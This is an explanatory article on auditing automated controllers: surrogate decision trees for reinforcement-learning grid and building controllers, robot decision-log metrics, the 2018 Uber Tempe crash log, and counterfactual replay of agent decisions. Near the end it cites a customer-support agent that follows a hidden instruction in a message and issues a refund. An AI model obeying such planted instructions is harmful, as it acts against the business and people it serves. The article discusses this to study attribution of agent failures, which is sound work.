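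In practice, too, higher agreement with the original network does not guarantee better performance. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports one surrogate that agreed with a game-playing network 82.9% of the time but played badly, and a surrogate for another network that agreed only 54.7% of the time but played better than the original.

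"Fidelity" can also mean how far a controller's performance falls when researchers remove the features or moments that an explanation marks as critical. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes this kind of ablation as common. Its result is not comparable with an agreement percentage.

### How small disagreements grow

In a control loop, each action affects the states that follow. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in the same family of grid simulations. A line that stays overloaded for too long, such as 15 minutes, disconnects automatically, which can set off a cascade of further failures. After some disconnections, the controller must wait hours to reconnect the line. A surrogate that misses one switching action can therefore end up running a damaged grid that the original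 controller never faced.

Ross and colleagues give a bound on the damage for a surrogate fitted by behaviour cloning:

J(surrogate) ≤ J(controller) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost over T steps, with the cost of each step between 0 and 1, and ε is the probability that the surrogate disagrees with the controller in a state that the controller visits. The bound contains T² because the chance of at least one disagreement in T steps is at most Tε, and after the first one the surrogate may get everything wrong for the rest of the run, at a cost of up to T.

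A day has 288 five-minute steps, so T = 288. With 99.9% agreement, ε is 0.001 and T²ε is about 83, so the surrogate could on average add the equivalent of up to 83 steps of complete failure. With 99% agreement the bound is 829, which exceeds the number of steps in a day and so guarantees nothing. Ross and colleagues show that the bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the added failure does grow with the square of T. For the grid tree, which disagreed in 21.7% of test states, the bound is useless over a three-week episode. The tree still did well, since most problems are less severe than the worst case, but it took closed-loop runs to show this.

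DAgger replaces T²ε with uTε, plus a constant. Here ε is the disagreement rate on states from the surrogate's own runs, and u is the largest penalty that one wrong action can add if the original controller takes over immediately afterwards. If the controller can always repair a mistake with a penalty of 3, the 83 in the example shrinks to about 0.9. But if one missed action can black out the grid, u may be almost as large as T, which would remove most of the advantage.

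Later work, summarised in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), found that errors compound fairly mildly when states and actions are discrete, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) found that a different training objective can remove the penalty for long runs. With continuous actions, errors can grow exponentially, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that no change to the learning procedure can rule this out. Setting the output of a generator or a battery is a continuous action, while substation switching falls somewhere in between because it has discrete actions but continuous line flows.

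DAgger still treats all disagreements alike. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, constructed a problem in which the worse of two surrogates agrees with the controller more often, even on the states that the surrogates themselves visit. The worse surrogate always moves left and earns no reward, yet its rate of disagreement falls towards zero as the task gets longer. The better one always moves right and earns almost the full reward, but it disagrees in a sizeable share of states however long the task is.

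Their algorithm, VIPER, adds weights to DAgger:

weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and then following the controller, and V(s) is the total to expect from following the controller from the start. The weight is therefore the expected reward lost by taking the worst action in that state. VIPER samples states for the tree's training data in proportion to their weights. In the example with 10,000 states, each emergency has a weight of 1,000 and each calm state a weight of 1. With these weights, the idle surrogate's agreement drops from 99% to 9%, and the active surrogate's is 91%.

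Some networks, including the type in the grid study, don't estimate Q. For these, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the network's action probabilities, which measures how much more likely the network is to choose one action than another. That may not match the physical consequences of a mistake, particularly in rare emergencies for which the network had little training. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) proposes to learn from recorded runs how critical each state is, meaning how much the task's success depends on the action taken there.

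### Explaining the controller or replacing it

Engineers who want to explain a network that stays in service should test how closely the surrogate agrees with it on the states the network visits, or on those an investigator is asking about. How well the surrogate would run the plant does not matter for this purpose. Bewley even argues that a surrogate that outperforms the network is a bad result here, because it can hide the network's weaknesses.

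By this standard the grid tree is a doubtful explanation of the network. It completed 22 more episodes than the network, so in at least 22 episodes the network failed and the tree did not. Someone investigating those failures would learn little from the tree. The tree also relies on different inputs from the network, so its rules do not explain why the network acted as it did, even in states where the two agree.

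The same tree looks much better as a replacement for the network, because the engineer can then judge it on its own performance and safety rather than on its agreement with the network. In Bewley's simulated driving example, the largest trees matched the original controllers in more than 99.9% of unseen cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

Whether the simple model will replace the network or explain it also affects which data to collect. A replacement needs training data from the states its own actions will lead to, which DAgger provides. For an explanation, some of that data can be wasted, since a tree with 100 leaves may use several of them for situations the network never reaches. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) nonetheless uses DAgger to build a tree that serves only as an explanation. This makes sense if people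 will ask what the network would do in unfamiliar conditions, but the network's own records are better for investigating past decisions.

A formal proof about a simple model applies only to that model. Bastani and colleagues mathematically checked a decision tree that played a simplified game of Pong and found a case in which it would miss the ball. After they made the paddle slightly longer, they could prove that the tree never loses. The proof does not cover the neural network that the tree imitates, because the network may act differently in the states that matter.

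### State graphs and predicted consequences

A surrogate can also be a map. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) group a controller's recorded states into clusters and label each cluster in English. Arrows between the clusters show the actions the controller takes and where they lead. Two extra networks estimate each cluster's future reward and its risk of breaking a safety constraint.

The researchers tested the method on controllers that steer towards a goal around obstacles. Over about 2,000 simulated steps, the graph correctly predicted the basic controller's action 63.4% of the time. This fell to 42.8% when an attacker interfered with the controller's actions, and to between 31.7% and 34.3% for three versions with added safety mechanisms. In the paper's introduction, the researchers claim an error below 33.5% in the risk estimates, but only one of the five cases achieves this.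 The errors in the other four range from 43.1% to 62.8%.

A study with 270 students and online participants compared explanations that showed only the reward and risk estimates, only the graph, or both. Participants also watched videos of the controllers, then answered questions about what a controller would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

| Average share of correct answers | Estimates only | Graph only | Both (xSRL) |
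|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers with a safety mechanism | 68.9% | 73.7% | 77.4% |
| Controllers under attack without one | 48.1% | 60.4% | 60.4% |

Most of the benefit evidently came from the graph. More surprisingly, people answered 77.4% of the questions about the controllers correctly, even though the graph predicted the controllers' individual actions only about a third of the time. The questions were about broad tendencies, and the videos probably helped too. A graph this rough may be enough for an operator who wants to know when a controller tends to get into trouble, but it would be a poor basis for reconstructing a single decision.

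*CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) explains an action by its likely consequences. One of the controllers it was tested on chooses the picture quality of streamed video. That controller's reward is the sum of a term for high quality, a penalty for changes in quality and a penalty for stalling. The controller chose medium quality in one situation and high quality in another with a very similar history. LIME listed much the same input features for both choices. CrystalBox predicted that high quality would cause stalling in the first situation but not in the second, which makes the difference easy to understand.

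To make such predictions, Patel and colleagues run the controller in a simulator that replays recorded network conditions, add up each part of the future reward separately, and train a small neural network to predict the totals from the current state and action. Some of the runs start with an action the controller would not have chosen, so the neural network can also predict the results of alternative actions. Each prediction takes under 10 milliseconds, which is fast enough to warn of upcoming stalls. The same method could work for a grid controller whose reward combines line overloads, spare capacity and blackouts, if engineers have a simulator and enough recordings.

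CrystalBox's fidelity score is the error between predicted and actual reward components on recordings that the predictor has not seen, so lower is better. A low error shows that the forecast is accurate, but not that the controller chose the action because of the predicted consequences. In the L7 example, a network that ordered the shift from A to B because it was 17:40 would get the same explanation as one that responded to the overload, since the shift relieves the line in both cases. The forecast may be enough for an operator deciding whether to let the action go ahead, but an auditor who wants to know what the network responds to still has to change its inputs and see what happens.

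### The case for running the readable model itself

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when the stakes are high, people should use readable models from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones. A surrogate that always matched the original model would make the original unnecessary, so any surrogate worth having alongside it must sometimes be wrong. If the two agree 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user usually can't tell which. Even where the outputs match, the surrogate may use different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a model to COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But race correlates with age and criminal history, so COMPAS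 could have produced the same scores without using race.

Rudin also disputes the claim that readable models must be less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. The team could read the models, which helped them find errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from. Fixing these improved the predictions significantly.

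Control can be harder than prediction, and a small model may lose too much performance. Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, trained a controller for the battery of an office building with solar panels. On test data, the controller earned €568.49 more than the existing control system, while a decision tree fitted to it, with at most five levels, earned €29.34 more than the existing system. Butt and colleagues conclude that the trees cannot replace the learned controller, which uses price and demand forecasts in more complex ways. However, the controller's actions ranged from discharging at 60 amperes to charging at 60, and they reduced these to "charge", "idle" and "discharge" for the tree. That simplification may explain some of the loss, and a larger tree with more actions might recover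 part of it.

Other results are more favourable to Rudin. An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, started from a heating and cooling controller that was erratic as well as opaque. In the same weather, it had a more than 10% chance each of choosing the lowest heating setting, 15°C, and the highest, 22°C. They ran it repeatedly on many realistic situations, kept its most frequent choice in each and fitted a tree to those choices. Then they checked the tree against rules such as "if the room is too warm, the setting must be below the room temperature" and corrected any leaf that broke them. In simulation, the tree saved 68.4% more energy than the leading learned method and needed about a thousandth of the computation. The corrections deliberately made the tree less faithful to the original controller, which makes sense only because the tree was meant to replace the controller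 rather than explain it.

*Knowledge Distillation for Efficient Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning in Hardware-Constrained Energy Management Systems* (2026) cites another building controller whose tree-based copy kept over 91% of the original's performance. That copy was an ensemble of trees, which is harder to read than a single tree. Engineers can also do without a neural network. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control* (2024) tested a home energy controller on real equipment. The controller's decision tree came from an automated search over possible trees.

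In Kohler and colleagues' large comparison, small models almost always matched the expert networks on simple control problems, but on average fell short on simulated robots and video games. No type of model offered the best balance of readability and performance across all tasks. Engineers therefore have to fit a readable model and run it in their own plant's simulator to find out whether it sacrifices performance. The grid and heating studies show that a readable model can avoid any loss of performance, at least when the original controller is mediocre.

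If a readable model itself runs the plant, the fidelity problem disappears, because the path through the tree is the computation. The trace can store that path in very little space, and an auditor can read every rule in advance and rerun any decision by hand. But the explanation may still not give the operator a useful reason. The first test in the grid tree is which busbar one piece of equipment is connected to, and most decisions follow from a few such checks. An accurate explanation of a switching order might therefore never mention the overloaded line. Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that such rules may also generalise poorly when the same connections occur under different electrical conditions, and they recommend independent safety checks on every action. In one test episode, the tree's rules briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit.

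## Decision logs: a warehouse robot and the 2018 Tempe crash

Most automated machines combine several learned and programmed parts, unlike a single decision tree, and their designers have to decide what to record from each part. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) proposes a log format called TRACE and three scores for how useful the log would be to an investigator. In the paper's motivating example, a worker collides with a warehouse robot because it stops suddenly, and nobody can find out why it stopped.

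Temel's robot exists only in simulation, but investigators examined a real log of a fatal decision after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. That log makes it possible to ask what they would have learned from the three scores.

### What the robot writes down

The robot makes ten decisions a second. Each one passes through four layers, and each layer adds to the record:

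1. The perception layer turns sensor data into a list of objects. For each object, it stores a class such as "pedestrian", the position, a confidence for every possible class, and the evidence: which sensors contributed, with what weight, and from which region of their data.
2. The belief layer builds a graph with a node for each object. Rules compare pairs of objects and add links with probabilities. Conclusions that no sensor can observe directly, such as "aisle blocked", get their own nodes, with links back to the evidence.
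3. The action layer generates candidate actions, checks them against the robot's objectives and constraints, and picks one. It stores the command, the alternatives, a rationale, and the conditions under which it would have chosen differently.
4. The execution layer compares what the robot did with what it was supposed to do, and writes everything to a timestamped record with any warning flags.

In one logged decision, a worker was 1.5 metres away and the robot chose STOP. The rationale was "Pedestrian detected at 1.5m with collision risk 0.70." According to the stored conditions, the robot would have slowed down if the distance had been at least 2.0 metres, and would have continued if the risk had been below 0.2. The graph recorded the steps leading to the action in order: a scan by the LiDAR (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), a cluster of points, the class "pedestrian",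 the distance and the risk.

Read literally, the second condition in the log would let the robot drive on with a worker 1.5 metres away if the risk estimate were too low, which gives an engineer reason to check the risk calculation closely. The two conditions also overlap. At 2.5 metres and a risk of 0.1, the robot would both slow down and continue, and the log does not show which condition takes priority.

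### Three scores for a log

Evidence traceability (ET) is the share of the factors in a decision that the log links to a sensor reading:

ET = factors with a documented link to a sensor reading ÷ all factors that influenced the decision

Suppose the STOP decision depended on the worker's position, the worker's speed and the robot's own speed, and the log had lost the link for the worker's speed. ET would be 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. Temel adds a partial version that gives credit for incomplete chains. If the log contains two of a chain's three levels and lacks only the sensor reading at the end, that factor counts as 2 ÷ 3 instead of zero.

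Temporal continuity (TC) measures how much of a period the records cover:

TC = 1 − total length of the gaps ÷ length of the period

Decision reconstructability (DR) is supposed to measure whether an independent engineer could work out what the robot did, what else it considered and why it preferred the chosen action:

DR = [action in log] × [alternatives in log] × [rationale in log]

Each bracket is 1 if the entry exists and 0 if it doesn't, so one missing entry makes the product 0. A run's score is the percentage of its decisions with a DR of 1.

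Temel ran five scenarios of 100 decisions each, which at ten decisions a second is 50 seconds of driving in total:

| Scenario | ET | TC | DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear path | 96.4% | 100% | 96.6% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 99.0% | 100% | 98.2% |
| Pedestrian within 2 metres | 99.5% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Several pedestrians | 98.3% | 100% | 98.0% |
| Forklift on collision course | 100% | 99% | 98.8% |
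| Reported overall | 98.6% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

### Where the percentages come from

A simulated robot has no hardware to fail, so Temel had to choose the failure rates. The program corrupts the evidence links of 3% of objects, loses 2% of the links in the belief graph, cuts short 2% of the rationales and lets 2.5% of the stored conditions time out. The scores largely reflect these settings. With 2% of the rationales cut short, about 98% are complete, and the reported DR is 98.1%. If Temel had set the rate at 10%, DR would have been about 90%. The experiment shows that the four layers can work together and write complete records when nothing fails, but it can't show how often a real robot's records would be complete.

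The DR figures don't fit the formula either. With 100 decisions per scenario, a yes/no score can only produce whole percentages, but three of the five scenarios have fractional ones, such as 96.6% for the clear path. Temel also counts 23 of the 500 records as not fully reconstructable, which would give a yes/no score of 95.4%, not 98.1%. Part marks would explain both discrepancies. If the program deducted about 0.4 of a mark for each of the 23 incomplete records instead of a whole mark, the total would be 98.1%. The count of 23 is plausible, because the truncated rationales and the time-outs should together affect about 22 records.

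The table and the text give different figures for temporal continuity (TC). The five scenarios in the table average 99.8%, or one missing record in 500, while the text gives five missing records and a TC of 99.0%. When the gaps occur matters more than how many there are. The only gap in the table is in the forklift scenario, and Temel attributes the gaps to delays in writing records under heavy load. A real robot with the same weakness would lose records mostly in busy and dangerous moments. The formula gives a gap during a collision the same weight as a gap in an empty aisle, and a TC of 99% over a full day allows more than 14 minutes of gaps.

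Evidence traceability has a similar inconsistency. Temel reports that 7 of 500 decisions were not fully traceable. For the average to be 98.6%, each of those seven would have to score zero, and the standard deviation would then be about 12 percentage points. The reported standard deviation is 7.0, which would require roughly 20 or more incomplete decisions. None of these discrepancies is large, and running the available simulation code could settle them.

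The comparison with other explanation methods is much weaker. Temel gives ET scores of 30–35% to SHAP, 25–30% to LIME, and 20–25% to attention weights, which show how strongly some neural networks weight each part of their input. Temel did not run any of these methods and acknowledges in a footnote to the results that the scores are estimates based on what each method is designed to do. SHAP and LIME get a TC of 0% because they keep no record from one decision to the next. That score depends on the software around them, since an engineer who stored the SHAP values for every decision would get the same TC as the robot. Temel is right that attributions contain no rejected alternatives or rationale, but this follows from what an attribution is, so the percentages aren't needed to show it.

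### A stated reason and the actual cause

A more serious problem, which exact figures would not fix, is that DR checks only that the log contains a rationale. A program would pass if it wrote "stopped as a precaution" after every decision, or if it wrote specific but false reasons.

ET has a different weakness. Its denominator should include every factor that influenced the decision, but Temel computes all the scores only from the log. A factor that influenced the robot but wasn't logged is therefore missing from both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose a learned planner stops partly because of glare from the floor, but the log lists only the worker's distance and the collision risk, both linked to the LiDAR. ET is then 2 ÷ 2, or 100%, although the log documents only two of the three factors. ET also counts a factor as fully traceable if it has any link to evidence. In Temel's simulation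 the camera was unavailable in 12% of decisions, but this doesn't lower the score of a factor that still has LiDAR evidence.

How much this matters depends on how the designers connect the log to the planner. If the planner consists of explicit rules and the rationale is the rule that applied, the reason in the log is the cause, as it is with a decision tree. But Temel also presents TRACE as a wrapper for existing modules. These may be neural networks, and they only have to expose intermediate results such as detected objects and candidate actions. If a network picks the action and separate code generates the rationale, the rationale can diverge from the network's actual basis for choosing, just as a surrogate can diverge from the controller it imitates. Although the graph is called "causal", the last link in the STOP chain records only that the action came after the risk calculation, not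 how much the risk contributed to the choice.

The stored conditions are more valuable than the rationale in this respect because an engineer can test them. For example, the engineer can replay the STOP decision with the worker 2.0 metres away and see whether the robot slows down instead of stopping.

Temel also acknowledges that the metrics don't measure whether investigators would find the records useful. The planned user studies with investigators could test that, and could also include some records with deliberately false rationales to see whether they notice.

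### The cost of keeping the records

Writing the records takes the simulated robot about 0.12 milliseconds per decision. Temel describes this as about 1% of the available time, but at ten decisions a second the robot has 100 milliseconds for each, so it is closer to 0.1%. Storage is the larger expense. Each record takes up 2–5 kilobytes, which adds up to 72–180 megabytes an hour, or 1.7–4.3 gigabytes a day. Temel considers a fleet of 100,000 robots and a retention period of six months, taken from the EU's AI Act:

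100,000 robots × 180 days × 1.7–4.3 GB ≈ 31–78 petabytes

A petabyte is a million gigabytes, so Temel's estimate of more than 30 petabytes is the low end of the range. Temel expects ordinary lossless compression to shrink the records by a factor of 3 to 5, and storing only the changes from one decision to the next to save another 60–80%. Together, these would shrink the total by a factor of 7.5 to 25, leaving roughly 1 to 10 petabytes. Starting from 30 petabytes, Temel projects 2–5 petabytes and notes that nobody has checked this at scale.

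The other proposal is to keep every record in full for 24 hours, and after that only the flagged ones, with summaries of the rest. This works for a collision, which somebody notices at once, but less well for a fault discovered months later, such as a robot that has been passing workers slightly too closely since a software update. No single decision would have been flagged, so by then only the summaries would be left.

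Grid controllers need much less storage for their logs because they decide less often. A controller that makes one decision every five minutes makes 288 a day, and at 5 kilobytes each, a year of records would take up about half a gigabyte. Records for a large grid would be bigger, but even at a hundred times the size, a year of them would fit on an ordinary laptop. The cost of storage is therefore a weak reason for a company to discard records of routine decisions.

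These figures leave out the raw sensor data. A 5-kilobyte record can hold a reference to a LiDAR scan but not the scan itself. Without the scan, an investigator can see that the robot classified something as a pedestrian but can't check whether it was one.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted for self-driving tests hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an Uber employee behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot regulate, published its findings as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

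The driving system detected objects with LiDAR, radar and cameras and classified each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle's goal, for example, was normally to continue along its lane. If the predicted path crossed the car's own, the system changed its plan.

The log shows what the system made of the woman with the bicycle:

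| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classified as | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (by radar) | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (by LiDAR, like all later entries) | Stationary; not in the way |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the way |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane to the left; not in the way |
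| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other by turns | Stationary and moving along the left lane by turns |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the way |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane; not in the way |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; plan to steer round it on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; too late to steer round it; braking suppressed |
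| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Still in the path; suppression ends; alert sounds; plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The pedestrian was walking across the lanes the whole time, but the system never predicted this. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. It treated any object with no history as either stationary or following a lane, depending on its class. Each time it kept one classification long enough to use her movements, it soon switched to another and started again.

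The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), and avoiding the woman would have required harder braking. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact, and by a rough calculation, stopping from 43 mph in that distance takes over 8 metres per second squared. In such an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second while it checked for a false alarm and gave the operator a chance to take over. After that second, it would brake up to the limit only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually, without braking hard to lessen the impact.

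### What the log could settle

The log shows that radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, so the sensors had not failed in the dark. The system reported no faults during the trip, and the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* describes it as operating normally. A log that stored only malfunctions would therefore have been empty.

The log also showed why the car began to slow down about 1.5 seconds before the crash. The system had planned 3.6 seconds before impact to slow down for a right turn at the next junction. In a record of speed alone, the slowdown would have looked like a late reaction to the pedestrian.

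Investigators established what the operator was doing from other records. She told them she had been using the tablet on which operators report problems with the driving system, but its data showed that she had not touched it in the 19 minutes before the crash. Records that police obtained from the providers of her phone's video apps showed that a television programme had been streaming throughout the trip. Footage from the camera facing her showed that she spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards where she had put the phone, including from about six seconds to one second before impact.

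The investigators could check some of the driving data against Volvo's own control modules, which had recorded the last seconds separately, and the speeds and movements matched. But the Volvo modules had no data on classifications or predicted paths, so the investigators relied on Uber for these. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber supplied a data summary and, on request, a playback of the sensor data. *Highly Automated Vehicles*, Sumwalt's (2019) testimony to the US Senate as chairman of the NTSB, describes this dependence as a general problem. Investigators had no commercially available tools for independently reading vehicle data beyond the standard crash recorder, and the manufacturers controlled access to that data.

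A utility could avoid this problem by writing into its contract that it keeps the controller's traces itself, in a format it can read without the supplier's help. It would still need the supplier to explain what some entries mean.

### What the investigators had to learn elsewhere

The log recorded when the system suppressed braking, but not why Uber had designed it to do so. Uber explained that it was worried about false alarms, which could have made the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The log also recorded the system's wrong predictions, but explaining them required a description of the software. The design did not include crossing the road away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian, and a log of the paths a system considers can't show which paths it is unable to consider.

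The company's explanation also changed during the investigation. The NTSB's preliminary report said that, according to Uber, emergency braking was not enabled while the computer was driving, and the system was not designed to alert the operator. The final report describes a one-second suppression of braking, after which the system could brake if this would prevent a crash, and an alert that sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Under both descriptions the car hit the woman without emergency braking, but they call for different repairs, and only the second explains what the car would have done if it had recognised the danger earlier. The events in the log were the same throughout, so the descriptions differed because of what the investigators had learned about the rules behind those events.

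Even with the design documents, it remained unclear why the system failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. The missing goal explains only why it would have mispredicted a pedestrian's path. The NTSB mentions the absence of a crosswalk as the reason for both failures, but by its own description, the software could correctly classify pedestrians outside crosswalks and even predict that they would cross, if it tracked them for long enough. The log records that the classifier chose "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, but not which features of the scan led to this choice. An attribution or an ablation on the stored scan might have helped identify them, though both methods have limitations.

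Uber had kept the sensor data from the crash, so it could rerun the event with newer software. It reported that the September 2018 version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. That version contained many changes, so the rerun doesn't show which of them caused the improvement.

Volvo had fitted the car with automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during tests, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies. As a result, there is no log of what Volvo's system would have done. In a simulation by Volvo, which assumed perfect sensors, the system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

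The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision had contributed. Much of the evidence came from interviews, company files and tests at the site, and even a perfect trace of the driving system would not have contained it. Five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Managers rarely checked the videos of operators, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. Police officers returned to the road at night with the same car and found that a driver could see a person with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

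### How the crash log would have scored

Temporal continuity would probably have been close to 100%. The log covered the whole trip, and the investigators mention no gaps. The design also helped, because a fault in data recording could make the system hand control back to the operator. The entries appear to be a tenth of a second apart, like those of Temel's robot, so there were more than 50 between the first detection and the impact.

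Evidence traceability (ET) depends on what counts as a factor. The decision to suppress braking at 1.2 seconds used three factors from sensors: the classification as a bicycle, the bicycle's position in the lane and the speed of the car. If only these count, ET is 3 ÷ 3, or 100%. But the decision also depended on three rules: the braking limit, the one-second suppression and the loss of previous positions after each change of class. No sensor reading can support a rule, so including the rules lowers ET to 3 ÷ 6, or 50%. The lower figure is more informative, since Uber changed the suppression and the handling of previous positions after the crash. A better metric would count a rule as traceable if the log identified the software version and the setting in force. The investigators knew the version, 2018.071.3p1, so they knew which design to ask about.

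The log recorded the system's actions and at least some alternatives, such as the abandoned plan to steer to the right. But it apparently contained no written rationale, so on a strict reading decision reconstructability (DR) would have been 0 for every decision. If the marker for suppressed braking counts as a rationale, DR for that decision rises to 1. Yet the marker meant little to anyone until Uber explained it, and with that explanation the investigators reconstructed the decision in detail. DR can therefore be 0 for a decision that people later understand well.

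It can also be 1 for a decision that is badly wrong. If Uber's car had used Temel's format, its record 2.5 seconds before impact might have read: "Bicycle in left lane, moving along the lane. Continue, because no object is on a collision path. Would brake if the bicycle's path crossed this lane." With links to the LiDAR data, this decision would score 100% on all three metrics. The rationale would also be faithful, because the car did continue for that reason.

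The mistake was in the prediction, and the log contains the data needed to catch it. One second later, the same object was partly in the car's lane, where the system had predicted it would not be. An auditor could compare every predicted path with the object's later positions and calculate how often the system was wrong, including on trips where nobody was hurt. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash, and their operators said they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks.

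## Replaying a recorded decision to find its cause

Uber changed many parts of its software before rerunning the Tempe crash. Counterfactual replay is a stricter method that reruns a recorded decision with one step changed and the rest held as it was. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) works out what such a replay can show and what a log must contain to make it possible. The paper covers systems that reach a decision through a series of model calls, data look-ups and calls to other software (tools). A language model that advises a control room may well work this way.

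### Why an ordered log is not enough

A log can list every step in order without showing which one the outcome depended on. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a customer-support agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The refund call is the harmful entry in the log, but it only carried out the decision made in the previous step.

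Asking people or language models to read the log and name the decisive step is also unreliable. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that a rule that always picks the last step matched the official labels 67% to 96% of the time. They also used replay to check 596 failed customer-service runs for a step that had put the correct result out of reach, and found one in only 66 runs (11%). In the others, the agent had stopped while the goal was still reachable, so any "decisive step" in the labels was chosen by convention.

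### Three ways to measure a step's effect

Mahale adopts five interventions from Shah: rerunning a step's decision, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's result, editing the model's input, and swapping the model. The main one is rerunning the decision. Language models generate text partly at random, so the decision may come out differently, and an analyst can measure how much the outcome changes on average.

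The result depends on what happens to the later steps. Let aₖ be the action at step k, a′ₖ the new draw, u the random numbers behind each step, Y the outcome of a replay and y the outcome of the recorded run. E again means an average, and "do" means that the replay sets the action:

marginal total effect = E[ Y | do(aₖ = a′ₖ), later steps decide again with fresh u ] − y

fixed-randomness total effect = E[ Y | do(aₖ = a′ₖ), later steps decide again with recorded u ] − y

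direct effect = E[ Y | do(aₖ = a′ₖ), later steps repeat their recorded actions ] − y

Mahale tests these measures on a chain of four steps with a known answer. The steps in the paper are little more than coin tosses, so the labels below are invented, to connect them to the overloaded line L7:

- **Step 0:** the system fetches a weather bulletin, which has no influence on the outcome.
- **Step 1:** it looks up the rating of L7 and gets either 500 MW (a₁ = 1) or 550 MW (a₁ = 0), with equal probability.
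- **Step 2:** it writes a note for the shift log, which has no influence either.
- **Step 3:** it drafts an order. With probability q = 0.9 the draft fits the rating, which means shifting power (a₃ = 1) at 500 MW and doing nothing (a₃ = 0) at 550 MW. Otherwise it does the opposite.

The outcome is the urgency of the alert that reaches the operator:

Y = w·a₁ + (1 − w)·a₃

With w = 0.5, half the urgency comes directly from the rating and half from the draft. In the recorded run, the look-up returned 500 MW and the draft ordered a shift, so the urgency was 1.

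| Step | Marginal total effect | Fixed-randomness total effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Bulletin (inert) | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1. Rating look-up (decisive) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 2. Note (inert) | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Draft order | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The marginal measure gives the useless bulletin exactly the same score as the rating, because replaying the bulletin also reruns every step after it. The look-up then returns 550 MW half the time, and the average urgency falls from 1 to 0.5. Mahale proves that the two scores are equal on every run of this chain, so extra replays can't separate them.

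Holding the randomness fixed solves this. The look-up gets the same random number as before and returns 500 MW again, so the bulletin scores exactly 0. The look-up still scores −0.50, because a 550 MW rating lowers both halves of the urgency. Its direct effect is −0.25, since the draft still orders a shift and only the rating's own half changes. The other −0.25 is the mediated effect, which works through the draft.

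The direct effect shares a weakness with ablations. It combines a 550 MW rating with an order to shift power, and the system would produce that combination only one time in ten.

### When the decisive step scores zero

The draft follows the rating if its random number, between 0 and 1, is below 0.9. In the recorded run it was 0.77. If it had been 0.95, the draft would have done the opposite of what the rating called for, ordering no shift at 500 MW, with an urgency of 0.5. If the look-up then runs again and returns 550 MW, the draft uses the same 0.95, does the opposite again and orders a shift, still with an urgency of 0.5.

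On about one run in ten, the rating's two influences cancel exactly, so its fixed-randomness effect is 0, the same as the bulletin's. The marginal effect is also 0 on those runs, but the direct effect is still −0.25.

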